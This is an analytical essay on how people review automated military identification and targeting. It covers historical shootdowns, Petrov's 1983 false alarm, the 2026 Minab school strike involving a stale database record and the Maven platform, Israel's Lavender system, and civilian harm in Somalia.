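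World Israel News' *‘WSJ’: US probing whether friendly fire downed F-16 near Hormuz* (2026) summarises conflicting explanations for the crash. The Wall Street Journal reported that American investigators were considering friendly fire, among other possibilities. The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was treating the crash as a likely Iranian missile hit. Iran's military claimed that another American F-16 had shot the jet down, and President Trump said that it might have had a mechanical problem. Until investigators settle the cause, the crash is not evidence about how well crews identify aircraft.

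### Comparing the investigated cases

| | Vincennes | Patriot and the Tornado | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the mistaken belief | Crew members linked a stray IFF reply to the airliner | Software classified the jet as a missile | The crew believed that IFF worked and all jets had landed |
| Best evidence against it | Altitude on several consoles | Flight path, if the crew had waited | Information from the carrier and other units |
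| Time | 7 minutes from detection, under 1 minute for the final decision | About 1 minute | Two shots within about a minute |
| Most useful check | Read the altitude | Wait briefly or contact another unit | Ask whether all the jets were back |

Training crews simply to trust or to question the system would not address all three cases. The Patriot crew needed more reason to question the software's label, while the Vincennes crew should have paid more attention to the machine's measurements. The Gettysburg's watch needed to know which machine had failed.

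Each crew was under time pressure, but some of the most useful work could have happened before the last minute. Engineers could have made the Vincennes's display show altitude, the Army could have narrowed Patriot's criteria, and the Gettysburg's crew could have told each new watch about the IFF faults.

Fogarty's team could find the right evidence more easily than the crew could, because it had days to study recordings of a seven-minute flight and knew from the start that the aircraft was an airliner. But the recordings could not show what Rogers and his air-defence adviser had selected on their consoles, so the investigators had to rely partly on witnesses' memories.

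The U.S. Department of Defense removed most of the rules of engagement from the public version of the 1988 report, the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, and the Navy redacted many conclusions about the Gettysburg. Outsiders therefore cannot fully judge whether each crew followed its orders or whether those orders were reasonable.

The cases also come from a biased sample, because investigators study the aircraft that crews shoot down. The day before the Vincennes fired, USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 without shooting at it. There is no complete count of such encounters, or of friendly aircraft that crews first mistook for enemies and then recognised. Researchers can learn from these investigations how a review failed, but they would need that count to estimate how often reviews fail.

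### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Stanislav Petrov made a well-known decision not to accept an alert about nuclear missiles. He was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when its satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. With only minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, he reported a false alarm.

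David Hoffman interviewed Stanislav Petrov for The Washington Post in 1999. Petrov said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he knew the warning system was new and had flaws. He described his decision as partly a gut feeling. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

His argument about the number of missiles was sensible because it used evidence that the satellite system did not use. Suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with about five missiles, but that half of all false alarms would show about five. Seeing five would then divide the odds of a real attack by 50.

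Those figures are invented, and Petrov could not have known the true ones. An enemy might also have launched a few missiles to disrupt Soviet communications before a larger attack. If the five missiles had been real, his report would have used up some of the few minutes the Soviet leadership had to respond.

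## Military target lists reviewed at speed

Petrov had only minutes because real missiles would already have been in flight. A naval base on a target list will still be there next week, so officers can order new photographs of it or look up its address online. But they may also be short of time, because the list can have a thousand entries and commanders set the deadline.

Target records are also based on older evidence than radar tracks, which are estimates of where an object is now. A target record contains what somebody concluded about a place when they last looked at it, perhaps ten years ago.

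### How a building gets onto the list

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, draws on interviews with former military leaders to describe the usual American process for deliberate targets, which armed forces choose in advance. Analysts build target lists over decades from intelligence and satellite photographs, and military lawyers examine the lists. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images for changes.

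Target vetting is a further check that tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, although a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign.

American planners now do much of this work in the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024. Users can select a target on a map, compare the weapons within reach and order the strike. The platform also displays objects identified in drone and satellite pictures by separate Maven programs, and people confirm or reject these identifications. Those programs are identification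 classifiers, but a building from an old database can appear on the same screen even if no classifier has examined it.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report that relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. It reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

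The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013. By 2016, they show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate school entrance. By 2018, they show brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Military Times, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that the school had its own website.

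The American targeting database still listed the building as a military facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to that database. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

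In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says officials had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Preparing lists of recommended targets had taken hours in past conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Staff put the Minab site into Maven with the others, and it became a recommended target for the first day. It then went through further human review, and confidence that it was military stayed high at every stage.

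*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report, citing sources, that the targeting platform carried alerts that old records needed rechecking, and that senior commanders chose to set them aside. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. Updating mobile targets first makes sense, because a missile launcher's position can be out of date within an hour, but records of fixed sites can also become outdated, as when a building is turned into a school.

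The Pentagon had also dismissed most of the staff whose job was to reduce civilian deaths. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a few posts. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine, and they included mapping where civilians were. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year, but this claim concerns many strikes rather than the Minab strike in particular.

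### What the Pentagon has published

The Pentagon has published almost nothing about the cause of the school strike. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation by a general from outside CENTCOM and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The investigator's findings reached CENTCOM in April. A US official told Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that the process had been delayed since then because failures going back years needed further investigation. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the findings were still unreleased on 26 November.

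The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had found American forces responsible and blamed outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

Cohen also reports that by early July the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for its usual in-depth review of a notable strike. One official said the general's investigation was meant to replace that review, while another source thought both could have proceeded at the same time.

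The public therefore knows about the cause mostly from anonymous sources. Some may have wanted to protect their own part of the organisation, and outsiders cannot check their accounts against the records.

### An old label

The Minab label was a stale record that was apparently correct when someone entered it and became wrong when the building changed. In a classification error, a program mislabels current evidence, as when it mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher. No published account shows that a classifier misidentified the school as a base.

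Stale records accumulate with the time since anyone last checked the list, whereas sensor faults accumulate with hours of use and classification errors with the number of cases. Suppose that 0.5% of military sites change to civilian use each year. On a list of 1,000 sites last checked a year ago, about 5 will be wrong. If the last check was ten years ago, about 49 will be wrong, even if every original label was correct.

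Review fails when someone could have discovered a mistake before the strike but did not. At Minab there were several chances to catch it. Analysts could have compared recent photographs with older ones or searched for the school online. Adding reviewers who consulted the same database would have helped little, because they would all have trusted the same wrong entry.

### Maven's part in the mistake

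Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. If the officials are right, the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody or something had checked the record. More time per target might not have prevented this error of omission, because the staff would have seen no reason to check the record themselves.

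In March, former military officials who spoke to Albergotti instead blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. They argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. The New York Times reported a similar internal finding of a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". Völkerrechtsblog quotes this finding but doubts that human error can be separated from software that shapes how people see the intelligence.

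Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users often come to expect more of such software than the contract promises.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Maven could have worked exactly as designed while staff relied on it for a check it did not perform. The record was wrong long before Maven used it, and people had missed the mistake in earlier, slower reviews. Still, Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried the faulty intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed, with fewer opportunities to verify it. This is plausible, but showing how many mistakes the speed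 caused would require a comparison with similar lists prepared without Maven.

CNN's report of ignored alerts is harder to reconcile with accounts of staff who expected a warning and saw none. The staff who ignored alerts and those who saw none may have been different people, or the alerts may have only marked records as old. If, for example, 600 of 1,000 target records carry such an alert and 5 of those 600 are now civilian sites, a site with an alert has about a 0.8% chance of being civilian. That is too low to justify dropping the target, but easily high enough to justify checking a recent photograph when a mistake could mean striking a school full of children.

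The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do so at Minab, that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. The United States chose when to attack Iran, so it was at least partly responsible for its shortage of time, unlike a ship's crew facing an incoming missile.

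### One target every 86 seconds

Striking a thousand targets in 24 hours means one strike every 86 seconds on average. This rate does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because reviewers can start days before the first missile and many can work at once.

Suppose planners had five days to check 1,000 targets and each review team worked ten hours a day. Forty teams could spend two hours on each target and two teams only six minutes, but the strike rate would be the same. Outsiders do not know how many people checked the list or how they divided their time, so they cannot calculate the real review time per target. The "several minutes" that Maven took describes how quickly staff could put a list together, not how long they spent reviewing it.

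The strike rate affects how much checking is needed to plan the next day's attacks. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that after three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. If a proper check takes two hours, 500 new targets a day require 1,000 hours of work, or 100 people each checking for ten hours. With fewer people, either the queue grows or the checks get shorter. Defense One concludes from the Minab strike that Maven lets the process move faster than people can validate its steps.

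### Israel's Lavender system

The Israeli military's Lavender system marks people, rather than buildings, as potential targets. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man, and that the system was known to be wrong in about 10% of cases.

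The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Later reporting also casts doubt on the claim that operators had only seconds to decide. Kahn and colleagues, citing 2024 reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of The Washington Post, call the claim "likely incorrect" and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. They say this in a short footnote that relies on one news report, so it does not settle the matter. Both explanations could also be true, because commanders can accept weak evidence and allow little time to check it. *Black Box Warfare* describes an experiment in which Israeli personnel often rejected an AI system's recommendations,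 but an experiment cannot establish what officers did in Gaza.

The 10% figure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless people wrongly marked. If 10% is the share of marked people who were not militants, then 37,000 names would include 3,700 mistakes. If the system had processed a million people, its false positive rate would be only about 0.4%. An officer approving a target needs the 10% figure, because it estimates the chance that a marked person is not a militant.

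Checking that the target is a man would remove few of those mistakes. If almost everyone on the list is male, whether or not the label is right, confirming that a target is male barely changes the probability that he was labelled correctly. Twenty seconds might be enough to notice one decisive fact, such as a record that the person had died or shared a militant's name, but not to work through months of phone data.

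More targets also mean less time for each, unless the number of reviewers grows. Tech Brew reports a former Israeli chief of staff's claim that one AI system could generate about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously. One officer could spend a week on each of 50 targets a year, but reviewing 100 a day for an hour each would take 13 officers working eight-hour shifts.

### How accurate Maven is

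The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are at least two years old. Military Times, citing Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, says Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Analysts presumably also do worse in bad weather, so that figure is not comparable with their overall 84%.

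These figures measure accuracy at recognizing objects in images, such as telling a truck from a tree. They do not measure the accuracy of the whole platform or of a target list, and they have little bearing on Minab, where the known mistake was in a database.

At those rates, an analyst would have good reason to distrust the program. If the analyst and the program answered the same yes-or-no questions and made independent errors, they would disagree on about 43 in every 100, and the analyst would be right on 34 of those. The program could still be useful for searching video that nobody has time to watch, if people check what it finds.

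Maven has probably improved since then. CSIS reports that the platform's performance has risen dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer accuracy rate. In those exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison mainly measures output per person, which could increase without the share of wrong targets falling. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance in the Iran war.

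Confidence scores may not help reviewers find mistakes. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program from 2021 that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. A reviewer who believed that score would have trusted labels that were usually wrong. An Air Force general attributed the poor performance to training on the wrong data.

### Civilian harm in Somalia

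*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examines American strikes in Somalia, where US forces began using Maven in December 2017. It reports that civilian harm increased afterward and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it.

The timing alone cannot show that Maven caused the increase. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, so harm might have risen anyway. More strikes could also cause more casualties even if each strike was no more dangerous to civilians than before.

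Outsiders cannot compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, because the US military keeps the number of assisted strikes classified. The military may not have the records itself. When asked about a February 2024 airstrike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student, a spokesperson told Airwars (2026) and The Independent that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

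Without those records, even a large effect could be hard to see. Suppose 10% of ordinary strikes harm civilians and 15% of Maven-assisted ones do. If a quarter of strikes use Maven, the overall rate rises only to about 11%. A comparison of 100 strikes before and 100 after would then show about one more harmful strike, which could easily be chance. The same problem could hide a real reduction. The Airwars analysis is therefore a good reason to doubt confident claims that AI has made strikes safer for civilians, but weak evidence that AI made them more dangerous.

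One of Shabibi's cases comes from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. During the raid, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected this account and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat was telling the truth, Maven's correct detection contributed to a wrong decision because people misjudged who was in the vehicle.

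### Changes since Minab

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September 2026 summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the rechecks had already caught some anomalies.

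Checking each target against independent evidence addresses the mistake at Minab more directly than adding another reviewer who uses the same database. A school's website or a recent photograph of its playground is independent of an old military record. An AI system can search for such evidence on every target on the list, which a small staff could not do in a few days.

Suppose that 5 of 1,000 proposed targets are now civilian sites, and that the recheck flags 4 of them along with 5% of the others. That gives about 54 flags, of which 4 are correct. Spending two hours on each flagged target would take staff about 108 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for the whole list. But if hurried commanders dismissed the flags because most were false, as they reportedly dismissed the alerts about old records, the recheck would save nobody.

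Maven would not flag the fifth civilian site. Before Minab, some staff apparently trusted Maven to perform a check that it did not make. Now that it does make such a check, staff have more reason to trust it when it flags nothing, and they may be less likely to look for what it has missed. CENTCOM could measure this by planting known civilian sites in practice lists and counting how many both the software and the reviewers miss.

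Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that old intelligence will cause another such strike. Maven cannot correct the main intelligence database or remove a target by itself. If an analyst confirms that a building is a school but nobody changes the record, as happened after 2019, the next list may include the building again.
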